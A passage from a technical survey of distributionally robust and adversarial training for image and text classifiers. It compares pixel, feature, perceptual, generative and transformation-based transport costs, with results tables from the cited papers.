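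Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, train against the W2 adversary. They set the radius directly, because they argue that a fixed γ may be far from the right value for a chosen budget, and they approximate the worst case to first order. Because images share the budget, each batch's share depends on gradients across the whole training set, which they estimate from a 10% sample. Their objective extends TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for predictions that change under attack. They fine-tuned five RobustBench networks on CIFAR-10 for at most 20 epochs, with a budget of 8/255 in the ∞-norm.

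| Data used to train the original network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under W∞ attack (%) | Accuracy under W2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only, with data filtering | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Extra images from an outside collection | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
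| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

W2 accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell for all five networks. The three networks previously trained on extra data also lost pointwise robustness, perhaps because fine-tuning used only the original images. The W2 gains may be overstated, because each row is the best of eight configurations and the evaluation used the same kind of attack as the training. The ResNet-18 comparison suggests that this kind of attack is far from the worst case.

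### Tighter certificates

A certificate gives a lower limit on accuracy that holds against any future attack. The simplest kind bounds how fast the network's output can change. Let m be the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, and suppose that this gap changes by at most L per unit of distance in the chosen norm. Then no change to the input shorter than m/L can alter the prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a single L for the whole input space is often much too large, and that sharper bounds use local information and take more computation.

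The looseness comes from multiplying the norms of the layers. Take a network with two inputs whose first layer multiplies them by 1 and 0.1, applies ReLUs, and passes the results to an output that weights them by 0.1 and 1. The layer norms are 1 and about 1.005, so their product gives L ≈ 1.005. A ReLU network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and the steepest slope in this one is (0.1, 0.1), with norm 0.141. For a gap of 1, the steepest slope certifies a radius of about 7, while the product certifies a radius of about 1. Finding the steepest slope is impractical for a large network.

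*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses networks that assign a class to every pixel and have a known Lipschitz constant L. Any input change of size ε moves the output by at most Lε, so the paper computes the worst score over all output changes up to that size. This bound is pessimistic because some of those output changes may be impossible to produce with any input change of size ε, but computing it takes almost no extra time.

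Pointwise certificates also yield certificates for Wasserstein balls. If an image has certified radius r, a W2 adversary must incur a transport cost of at least r² to make the network misclassify it. Repeating the four-image calculation with certified radii in place of true distances gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Loose radii underestimate the transport cost of causing errors, so the guarantee is valid but may be weak.

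In 2023, Bai and colleagues proposed a faster estimate based on the first-order expansion of the worst-case loss. For a batch of 100 images, it took between 0.17 and 1.46 seconds, depending on the architecture, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. The estimate, which they call a lower bound, is one only as the radius shrinks to zero. At a radius of 8/255, it exceeded the accuracy that AutoAttack measured for some networks, so it cannot serve as a certificate at that radius.

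### When the adversary is strong

The condition γ > C/2 is hard to meet for a large network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) argues that C is intractable to compute, that the available bounds are likely to be enormous, and that a γ large enough to satisfy them keeps the adversarial images almost identical to the originals. Robust training is then nearly the same as ERM. A useful adversary needs a smaller γ, but then gradient ascent on each example can end at a poor local maximum.

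They identify a further inefficiency, which they call wasted transport. Suppose that two examples could exchange destinations and reduce the total squared distance moved. The final examples would be the same, and so would their losses, but the transport cost would be lower. An optimal adversary therefore never leaves such a saving available, for two examples or for any larger group. This property is called cyclical monotonicity. (If labels cannot change, the argument applies only within each class, because swapping the destinations of a cat and a dog could change their losses.)

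In the two-dimensional example, with γ = 3, gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the destinations reduces this total to 28.0 and raises the adversary's objective, summed over both points, from about 518 to 544. But the loss is about 469 at the second destination and 159 at the first, so sending both points to the second raises the objective to about 807. Most of the shortfall in this example therefore comes from a bad local maximum, and only a small part from wasted transport.

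One of their two remedies, multi-start particle ascent, addresses both problems. It runs gradient ascent on a batch, lets each example switch to any destination that the others have found, and repeats. The other remedy trains a single neural network, built as the gradient of a convex function, to move every example. Such a map is always cyclically monotone, a fact closely related to Yann Brenier's theorem, which gives the paper its name. Both remedies keep the squared Euclidean cost, so the criticism is about how researchers solve the inner problem, not which norm they choose.

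The CIFAR-10 results below use a Euclidean attack budget of 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for the same classes, and the corruption score averages over effects such as noise, blur and weather.

| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Corruptions (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12 | 0.20 | 87.12 | 81.92 | – |
| Pointwise adversarial training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 80.28 | 79.89 | 659 |
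| Gradient ascent on each example, fixed γ | 90.08 | 48.86 | 80.27 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 82.23 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.56 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Both remedies improve on older robust methods in every accuracy column, but they take longer to train. Wasted transport is a less convincing explanation of the gains. One baseline that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested wasted about seven times as much transport as gradient ascent on each example, yet reached a higher AutoAttack accuracy, 50.37%. The remedies also don't restore the certificate of Sinha and colleagues at small γ, because a certificate needs an upper bound on the inner objective, and a better search only finds a higher value of it.

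### Small perturbations as the intended use

ERM still has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. A defender of input norms can reply that a new collection of photographs is the wrong test, because Sinha and colleagues describe their work as a defence against small perturbations. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 almost never changes a photograph's correct label, so an infinite label cost is reasonable and any error the change causes is a real failure. The method succeeds by this standard, since ERM loses almost all of its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best robust model keeps more than half. Whether training on small perturbations also reduces reliance on a spurious background is a separate empirical question.

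The case for norms on the input is strongest for W∞ balls, where the radius limits the change to every image. In a W2 ball of radius 8/255, the adversary can leave 99% of the images unchanged and change the remaining 1% by up to 80/255 per pixel value. Some of those images may no longer have a clear label, yet training still penalises the network for not predicting the original label. Some of the errors behind the low accuracies under W1 and W2 attacks may therefore be on images that a person could not classify either.

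Whether a perturbation is small also depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by the ∞-norm budget of 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5. The Euclidean budget, however, allows a single value to change by about 16 times the ∞-norm budget. Neither ball contains the other, so a certificate for one budget does not cover the other.

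Enlarging the ball does not by itself extend the method to larger shifts. Sinha and colleagues observe that a large ∞-norm budget can make an image unrecognisable, while other norms allow concentrated changes to its important regions. They suggest that progress on large, visible perturbations may require moving beyond the ∞-norm.

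## The case for distances in the network's own features

A transport cost based on pixel norms can be larger for a harmless change than for one that changes the label. Suppose a white handwritten 3 fills a fifth of a black 32 × 32 colour image. Recolouring the background by changing each of its roughly 2,460 values by 0.5 gives a squared pixel distance of about 614. Adding the strokes that turn the 3 into an 8 might change 40 pixels, or 120 values, by 1 each, for a squared distance of 120. Recolouring the background therefore has about five times the transport cost of changing the digit, even though the image still shows a 3.

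In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) instead base the transport cost on distances between the network's internal representations of images. They want a network trained on one source of images to work on unseen kinds, such as road scenes in new weather, a problem now called single domain generalisation. They argue that a realistic shift, such as adding colour to a greyscale image, changes many pixels but little of the meaning. They chose distances between representations because earlier work had suggested that, in large networks, these usually track differences in meaning.

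### A cost computed in the last hidden layer

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image x into a vector of features, g(x). The final layer has a weight vector w_j for each class j. It computes the scores w_jᵀg(x), and the softmax function converts them into probabilities p_j. The transport cost that Volpi and colleagues use is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂² if y = y′, and ∞ otherwise

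The transport cost between two images with the same features is zero, however much their pixels differ. The duality theorem allows this, since it requires only that the cost from an image to itself be zero. The cost also depends on what the network has learned, so if the network relies on backgrounds, the cost of changing an image's background will be large.

Volpi and colleagues fix the penalty γ, as Sinha and colleagues do. The adversary still edits pixels, using backpropagation to compute the gradient of the feature distance with respect to the image.

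### The training procedure

The algorithm alternates between fitting the network and generating images that it finds hard:

1. Update θ by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the current dataset (100 steps in the digit experiments).
2. Hold the network fixed and draw examples from the current dataset. For each one, use gradient ascent on the pixels of x′ to increase ℓ(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂² (15 steps in the digit experiments).
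3. Add the altered images to the dataset with their original labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for K rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset.

Sinha and colleagues generate a new adversarial image for every update and then discard it. Here the altered images stay in the dataset alongside the originals. A later round can start from an already altered image and measure the cost from there, so changes can build up over several rounds.

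The algorithm does not check whether an altered image still matches its label. For a later version of the method, Peng, Qiao and Zhao (2021), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, explicitly assume that the label is unchanged as long as the ascent steps are small enough.

Volpi and colleagues describe the algorithm as a heuristic and motivate it as approximate gradient descent on the robust surrogate loss. They take the surrogate's gradient with respect to θ to be the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered image. This would be correct if the cost were fixed, but here the cost depends on θ through g, so the exact gradient also includes the term −γ∇_θc, which they omit.

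They also have no data for choosing γ, since the target images are unknown. One of their remedies is to train seven models with γ between 10⁻⁶ and 1 and use the most confident model's prediction for each test image.

### What the surrogate penalises

Two theorems describe the adversary and the resulting penalty. Both assume that some image produces every possible feature vector. The search over images then becomes a search over features, and with z = g(x),

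φ_γ = max over z′ of [ ℓ(z′, y) − (γ/2)‖z′ − z‖₂² ]

The first theorem locates the maximum approximately. Let ∇ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at z, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Replacing the loss with its second-order approximation and solving for z′ gives

z′ ≈ z + (γI − H)⁻¹∇

This is a regularised Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature and uses the term γI to limit the step's length. The adversary moves farther in directions where the loss curves upward. For example, if γ is 10 and the gradient has a component of 2 along some direction, the adversary moves by 0.2 when the curvature in that direction is 0 and by 0.4 when the curvature is 5. The approximation requires γ to exceed the largest possible curvature.

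The second theorem gives the size of the penalty. For the softmax loss, the surrogate exceeds the ordinary loss by approximately

(1/2γ) · ‖w_y − Σ_j p_j w_j‖₂²

The published statement has 1/γ, but its proof gives 1/(2γ). The expression compares the true class's weights with the average of all the classes' weights, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. This penalty pulls that average towards the true class's weights, unlike ridge regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero.

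With two classes and probability p on the correct one, the penalty is (1 − p)²‖w₁ − w₂‖₂²/(2γ). For the same weights, it is 2,500 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. Like the input-gradient penalty for pixel costs, it has almost no effect on examples that the network already classifies confidently.

Practical networks do not meet the assumptions. Pixel values are bounded, so a continuous network cannot produce every feature vector, and a layer that ends in ReLUs never produces a negative value. The second theorem also requires γ to exceed a threshold that depends on the final-layer weights. For ten classes with weight vectors of length 1, the threshold is 20, but most of the experiments use γ = 1, and some use values as low as 10⁻⁶.

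The formulas nevertheless reveal a tension in the argument for this cost. The loss depends on an image only through its features, so a recoloured digit with the same features as the original has the same loss, and the adversary gains nothing by creating it. The adversary can raise the loss only by changing the features, and the transport cost penalises every such change. The cost thus permits large changes to the pixels but gives the adversary no reason to make realistic ones.

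### Results on digits

Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on four other digit datasets. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, MNIST-M places MNIST digits over coloured backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from US mail. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs according to the main text but twenty according to the caption of the appendix table.

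| Training method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 | 54.8 | 40.6 | 78.9 |
| Feature cost, γ = 1, one round | 28.4 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 77.8 |
| Feature cost, γ = 1, four rounds | 33.5 | 58.4 | 44.1 | 76.8 |
| Feature cost, γ = 10⁻⁶, four rounds | 32.8 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 78.4 |
| Feature cost, γ = 10⁴, four rounds | 34.0 | 57.9 | 44.3 | 78.1 |

Four rounds raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points on the three datasets that look least like MNIST, although the network still misclassified about two thirds of the house numbers. On these datasets, the method also did better than dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and its gains added to those from ridge regularisation.

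On USPS, accuracy was lower than ERM's at all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds, by 0.1 to 3.1 points. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between USPS and MNIST, because their algorithm searches for hard, distant images and does not explore the region where USPS lies. Reducing the worst loss in an uncertainty set can thus increase the loss on milder shifts inside it.

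The choice of γ made no consistent difference, even over ten orders of magnitude. Volpi and colleagues consider it desirable that the method beats ERM on the three distant collections for any γ, because γ can't be tuned without target data. But the same finding weakens the case for the feature distance. At γ = 10⁻⁶, the limit of 15 ascent steps is almost the only restraint on the adversary, yet the accuracies are about as good as at γ = 1 or γ = 10⁴. The gains may come mostly from adding adversarial images to the training set, regardless of how distance is measured.

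### The comparison with pixel distance

Only one experiment directly compares the feature and pixel costs. Volpi and colleagues ran one round with γ = 10⁴, measuring distance first in features and then in pixels. They show the results in a bar chart and conclude that moving the constraint to feature space helps on unseen datasets. The appendix tabulates the feature-space runs but not the pixel-space runs. At this setting, the feature cost beat ERM by only 1.7 points on SVHN, 1.9 on MNIST-M and 1.6 on SYN.

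The same γ does not make the two adversaries equally strong. Suppose that a typical alteration has a pixel distance of 10 and a feature distance of 1. Both costs use the squared distance, so the pixel-space adversary would pay 100 times as much for the same alteration. It would hardly change the images, and training would stay close to ERM. The feature-space run could then win simply because its adversary was stronger. (A network can also rescale its features without changing its predictions, so even for the feature cost alone a given γ has no fixed meaning.)

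The published step size also casts doubt on the pixel-space result. With a step size of 1, a cost of ½‖x − x′‖₂² and γ = 10⁴, each ascent step after the first multiplies the displacement by about −10,000, so the displacement grows instead of converging. The result must therefore depend on implementation details, such as clipping the pixel values or averaging the distance over pixels.

The experiment shows that one feature-space run beat one pixel-space run, but we won't know whether feature distance is the better measure until someone runs a fair test on this benchmark. Such a test would tune γ separately for each cost or match the two adversaries by how much they raise the loss.

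### Results on road scenes

In their second experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained networks to assign a class to every pixel in images from SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-generated road scenes. They measured performance by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels given that class in both the prediction and the true answer is divided by the number given it in either, and the results are averaged over classes. They trained each network on 900 images from one location in one condition, such as a highway at night, then tested it in two other locations under five conditions each.

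Networks trained on highway scenes improved in all 50 combinations of training and test condition. Those trained on night scenes gained the most, with their average rising from 13.1% to 21.8%. Volpi and colleagues explain that an ERM model trained at night is strongly biased towards dark scenery, and that worst-case training can overcome this bias. But networks trained on spring scenes in a New York-like city got worse in nine of ten test settings, and their average fell from 20.2% to 17.9%.

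Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, ran the same method on three of the highway conditions and found much smaller gains. The table gives average mIoU in per cent.

| Training scenes | ERM → feature cost, original experiment | ERM → feature cost, Qiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, dawn | 16.3 → 22.4 | 18.7 → 19.7 |
| Highway, fog | 15.0 → 19.7 | 27.2 → 28.5 |
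| Highway, spring | 16.0 → 23.3 | 35.0 → 36.9 |

The ERM baselines in the later experiment are higher, in one case more than twice as high. The reason is unclear, since both experiments report the same kind of network, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Part of the original gain may have only made up for weak baseline training.

### Loosening the feature constraint

Qiao and colleagues argue that the feature cost is too restrictive. It is meant to allow images that differ greatly from the training data, but penalising movement in feature space keeps the generated images close to the originals. The same tension appears in the surrogate formula. They propose keeping the feature cost and adding a reward for images that look unlike the training set.

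The reward comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. Qiao and colleagues train one on the source images, using a variant called a Wasserstein autoencoder that also makes the codes follow a chosen distribution. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If V(x′) is the reconstruction of x′, the adversary maximises

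ℓ(θ; x′, y) − α · ½‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − V(x′)‖₂²

The corresponding uncertainty set contains distributions within ρ of the training data in feature space and at least η away in input space. Because it excludes the training distribution itself, the set is more like a ring than a ball. The combined cost can also be negative, so the duality theorem does not cover it.

They also changed how the network learns from the generated images. Each update takes a trial gradient step on the original data, measures the resulting loss on the generated images, and then adjusts θ to reduce both losses. This form of meta-learning produces a single model instead of an ensemble.

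The most informative results on what the feature cost contributes come from removing one component at a time. The digit column shows average accuracy over the same four collections as before. The other column covers CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, here at the highest severity.

| Training method | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.29 | 56.15 |
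| Volpi and colleagues | 54.62 | 58.26 |
| Qiao and colleagues, full method | 59.49 | 65.59 |
| … without the autoencoder reward | 55.43 | 61.92 |
| … with pixel distance from the original as the reward | 55.71 | 62.03 |
| … without the feature cost | 58.70 | – |
| … without meta-learning | 58.55 | 64.22 |

Removing the autoencoder reward lowers digit accuracy by 4.1 points, while removing the feature cost lowers it by 0.8. The reward also raises the Wasserstein distance between the generated and original images from 0.032 to 0.078. On this evidence, generating unfamiliar images matters more than keeping them close to the originals in feature space. The kind of unfamiliarity also matters, since rewarding plain pixel distance hardly helps.

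The feature cost still helps somewhat. Accuracy peaked at α = 1 and fell at higher values, and Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because the generated images stay too close to the originals. Accuracy also fell when β or the number of rounds became too large, which they attribute to the images drifting too far from the originals.

In the 2021 extension, Peng and colleagues drop the autoencoder and add random noise directly to the hidden features. A small auxiliary network learns how much noise to add. They also blend the labels of original and altered examples. These changes raised the digit average by a further 1.8 points and avoided the computation needed to train an autoencoder. The adversary no longer has to find an image that produces the altered features, and such an image may not exist.

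### Evidence since the original experiments

Other design choices can matter more than the transport cost. One is how the network rescales its activations. Batch normalisation, the usual method, uses averages from the training data, which fit corrupted images badly. *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with small networks that compute the averages for each image. The accuracies below are averaged over all five severities of CIFAR-10-C.

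| | Batch normalisation | Adaptive normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.8 | 82.0 |
| Feature cost of Volpi and colleagues | 75.7 | 86.0 |

Changing the normalisation improved ERM by 8.2 points. The adversary with the feature cost added 1.9 points under batch normalisation and 4.0 under adaptive normalisation, so it still has some value in a stronger network. For comparison, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gained 1.3 points over ERM on CIFAR-10 corruptions with a squared pixel distance and a better search. The networks differ, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two costs, but they do not suggest that the feature cost has a large advantage.

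On the digit benchmark, Fan and colleagues list averages of 54.6% for the feature-cost method and 68.5% for a method that searches for the most damaging combination of ordinary image transformations. These transformations encode human knowledge about how images vary, which a network trained only on MNIST has had little chance to learn.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat adversarial augmentation as a main line of work on single domain generalisation, but they consider its reach limited. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) says it can be highly effective but argues that augmentation methods cannot cover arbitrary styles far from the source. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) observes that adversarial examples often contain only localised changes. *Single Domain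 Generalization with Adversarial Memory* (2025) finds that large shifts remain hard to produce consistently, even when methods alter the statistics of hidden features. These criticisms appear in discussions of earlier work, in papers that propose rival methods, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but they agree with the complaint that Qiao and colleagues made in 2020.

Much of the newer work changes how the hard images are made. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) places the method of Volpi and colleagues alongside learnable image transformations and generative models. *PAPT++* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, and steers it towards images that give the classifier a high loss. Other recent work still uses the Wasserstein ball. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment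 for Domain Generalization* (2025) trains against the worst distribution in a W1 ball around the source data.

Another option is to use a feature space separate from the classifier being trained. *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) searches the 512-dimensional latent space of a pretrained face generator. The worst-case faces it finds change smoothly and in several different ways while keeping their pose and expression. The demonstration is only visual, with no accuracy figures, but a frozen generator keeps the distance from shifting as the classifier learns.

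### Text models and embedding space

Measuring distance inside the network is almost necessary for text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an identification number, but how close two numbers are is unrelated to how close the tokens are in meaning, so a norm on the numbers would be useless as a transport cost. Gradient ascent on the input also fails, because tokens are discrete and a small step from one does not produce another.

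An adversary could instead replace whole words. A 20-word sentence with ten possible replacements for each word has 11²⁰ variants, or about 7 × 10²⁰, too many to check one by one.

The model's first layer avoids this problem by converting each token into a vector, called an embedding, that can change by any amount. If the adversary adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of token i, the transport cost can be the sum of the squared lengths ‖δᵢ‖₂², and gradient ascent works as it does for pixels. This cost is more like a pixel norm than like the cost of Volpi and colleagues, because it measures changes at the start of the network, while theirs measures changes in the last hidden layer.

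An altered embedding usually matches no token, so training protects the model against inputs that nobody could type, which may or may not help with inputs that people do type. Embedding distance is also an imperfect guide to meaning, because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar embeddings. In film reviews, a change with a fairly low transport cost could therefore reverse the correct label. If the cost of changing labels is infinite, training would still teach the model to give the old label.

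Researchers nevertheless use the technique to make large language models safer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on methods that perturb embeddings and train the model to prefer desired responses over undesired ones despite the perturbation. It also gives more weight to the perturbed examples with the highest loss, and an f-divergence ball limits how far the weights can shift. The adversary can therefore both move examples in embedding space and reweight them.

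## The case for perceptual, generative and transformation-based distances

A distance computed in the classifier's own features reflects the classifier's mistakes and changes during training. Several researchers therefore base the distance on something outside the classifier, whether a separate network, a generative model, a list of image transformations or the layout of the pixel grid.

Most of this work comes from research on adversarial examples rather than DRO. Researchers usually define a set S(x) of allowed altered versions of each image x and train on the version with the highest loss. If S(x) consists of all images within distance ε of x, this training problem is the W∞ problem for that distance.

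### Perceptual distance from a separate network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, want a classifier that withstands any change too small for a person to notice. They approximate human perception with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), an existing distance based on the hidden layers of a convolutional network. Each layer produces a vector of activations at every position in the image. Dividing each vector by its own length gives ĝ_l(x) for layer l, which has width w_l and height h_l. The distance is then

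d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂, where φ(x) = (ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_L h_L))

Volpi and colleagues compare only the last hidden layer, whereas LPIPS compares all L layers. Because every feature vector has length 1, rescaling a network's features does not change the distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human judgement by showing online participants an original image and an altered one for a second each and asking whether they were the same. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack, computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. This is good evidence about kinds of attack, but averages can hide large errors on single images. When slight warping, recolouring and compression damage are about equally visible, LPIPS gives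 them similar distances, while pixel norms give them very different ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on the worst image within a perceptual bound and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the table, an image counts as correct under "all attacks" only if the classifier withstands every attack in a group that includes pixel-norm attacks, warping and recolouring. Perceptual training used none of these attacks.

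| Distance used in training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, all attacks (%) | ImageNet-100, clean (%) | ImageNet-100, all attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 85.0 | 4.0 | 75.3 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual, from a separate AlexNet | 71.6 | 27.8 | 75.7 | 25.5 |
| Perceptual, from the classifier itself | 82.4 | 21.9 | 72.6 | 32.5 |

Both perceptual distances do far better than the Euclidean one, but it isn't clear that using a separate network helps. The AlexNet distance scores 5.9 points higher than the other perceptual distance on CIFAR-10 but 7 points lower on ImageNet-100, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10.8 points lower. Comparing many normalised layers may matter more than taking them from another network. The strongest attack within the perceptual bound still reduced even the best classifiers to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100.

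A distance bound that allows only invisible changes is of limited use against shortcut learning, because it excludes visible changes such as replacing the sea behind a gull with a forest.

### Distance in a generator's latent code

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g that takes an image x and a code z and returns an altered version of x. The allowed changes are

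S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The training data are pairs of images, such as a photograph and the same photograph with fog added. The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. One part learns to encode the difference between the two images in a pair, and another learns to apply that code to a new image. A third part predicts which codes are typical for each image, and ‖z‖ measures distance from the typical code in units of the predicted spread. The transport cost is therefore small for typical changes and infinite for changes that the generator cannot produce.

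In their main experiment, Wong and Kolter learned the set from 12 kinds of corruption of CIFAR-10 images, all at the highest severity. They also tested on three corruptions left out of training. The last column gives accuracy when an adversary searches for the worst code within a radius of 3.9, the median size of the codes for real corruptions.

| Training images | Clean (%) | Corruptions seen in training (%) | New corruptions (%) | Worst code (%) |
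|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 |
| Random draws from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 |
| Worst draws from the generator | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 |

Training with the generator works better than training on the corrupted images directly, but drawing latent codes at random gives almost all of the benefit. Searching for the worst code makes no clear difference on real corruptions. The search helps mainly against an adversary that also searches the latent space, and it helps more at larger radii.

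In a second experiment, the task was to label the materials in scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under real changes of lighting, compared with 41.7% for worst-case training with the generator. Worst-case training did better only on worst-case codes, where its accuracy at the largest radius was 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for training on the photographs.

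Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, divide the code into a part z∥ that determines the label and a part z⊥ that does not. If dec is the generator and x = dec(z∥, z⊥), then

S(x) = { dec(z∥, z̃⊥) : z̃⊥ is any allowed value of the second part }

The adversary can change z⊥ at zero transport cost but cannot change z∥. Gowal and colleagues use StyleGAN, a face generator whose code has some parts that control coarse properties such as pose and others that control fine ones, mainly the colour scheme. Their adversary combines the coarse part (z∥) of one face with the fine part (z⊥) of another. This method reduced the error rate of a smile detector by 21%.

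The right division depends on the task. Changing the colours in a photo doesn't affect whether the person is smiling, but it can turn blond hair dark, which would make the label wrong in the CelebA hair-colour task. Gowal and colleagues admit that a suitable division is rarely available, because researchers do not always know which variations should affect the label.

Newer work uses flow and diffusion models. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, describe how a flow model moves each point x along a learned velocity field to a new point T(x). The shifted distribution is the distribution of T(x) when x is drawn from the original data, so it is easy to sample once T is learned.

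A map is more restrictive than a transport plan because it sends each example to a single destination. In the three-point example, A starts with probability 0.5 and must keep 0.2 while sending 0.3 elsewhere, so no map can turn P into Q. Cheng and colleagues point out that, for distributions with a density and a squared Euclidean cost, Brenier's theorem guarantees that some map has the same transport cost as the best plan. A flow with that cost is a new way to search an ordinary W2 ball. A flow changes what counts as near only if it uses a different distance or moves codes instead of pixels.

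### Distance in the parameters of named transformations

A modeller who knows which changes are harmless can name them directly. Let T(x, θ) be a transformation of image x with parameters θ, such as the amount by which it scales each colour. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest transformation that turns one into the other:

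d_T(x, x′) = min { ‖θ‖ : T(x, θ) = x′ }, or ∞ if no θ works

In their colour shift, θ has one entry for each of red, green and blue. The transformation multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its entry, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Doubling red and halving green corresponds to θ = (1, −1, 0) and a distance of √2, regardless of how many pixels change.

Kumar and colleagues use this distance as the transport cost in a W1 ball with fixed labels, and prove a certificate for the whole ball. Before classifying an image, they apply a random transformation to it, with parameters drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. If two images are close in d_T, their randomly transformed versions have similar distributions, so the classifier's accuracy on them must be similar too. Averaging over the transport plan gives, for any distribution within W1 distance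 ε,

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

where erf is the Gaussian error function. If the accuracy before the shift is 85%, an average colour shift of 0.2σ leaves at least 77%, and an average shift of σ leaves at least 47%.

The proof needs no bound on the network's slope or curvature and no search for a worst case, so it avoids the main weaknesses of the certificates for pixel norms. Computing a certificate for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 took about 25 seconds. The strongest result, a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, comes from randomly keeping only one colour channel. A colour shift only multiplies that channel by a constant, which the rescaling removes, so the network receives the same input.

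The proof requires a transformation for which applying θ₁ and then θ₂ is the same as applying θ₁ + θ₂, so −θ must undo θ. Covering part of an image fails this condition, because no later transformation can recover the covered pixels.

Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, combine a list of transformations with the feature-space cost of Volpi and colleagues. They chain together up to three of 12 standard image operations, such as rotation and translation, into a transformation τ with adjustable parameters ω. The adversary then uses gradient ascent on ω, instead of on the pixels, to increase

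ℓ(θ; τ(x; ω), y) − λ‖g(τ(x; ω)) − g(x)‖₂²

Here λ plays the role of γ, and labels are fixed. A change has a low transport cost if the listed operations can produce it and it barely alters the classifier's features. Changes that those operations can't produce are forbidden. The feature cost must also be high for changes that alter the true label, such as rotating a 6 until it becomes a 9.

The table gives average accuracy on image collections that the network did not train on. The digit test is the same as before. In PACS, the network trains on photographs and is tested on art, cartoons and sketches. DomainNet is a similar but harder test with 345 classes.

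| Training method | Digits (%) | PACS (%) | DomainNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
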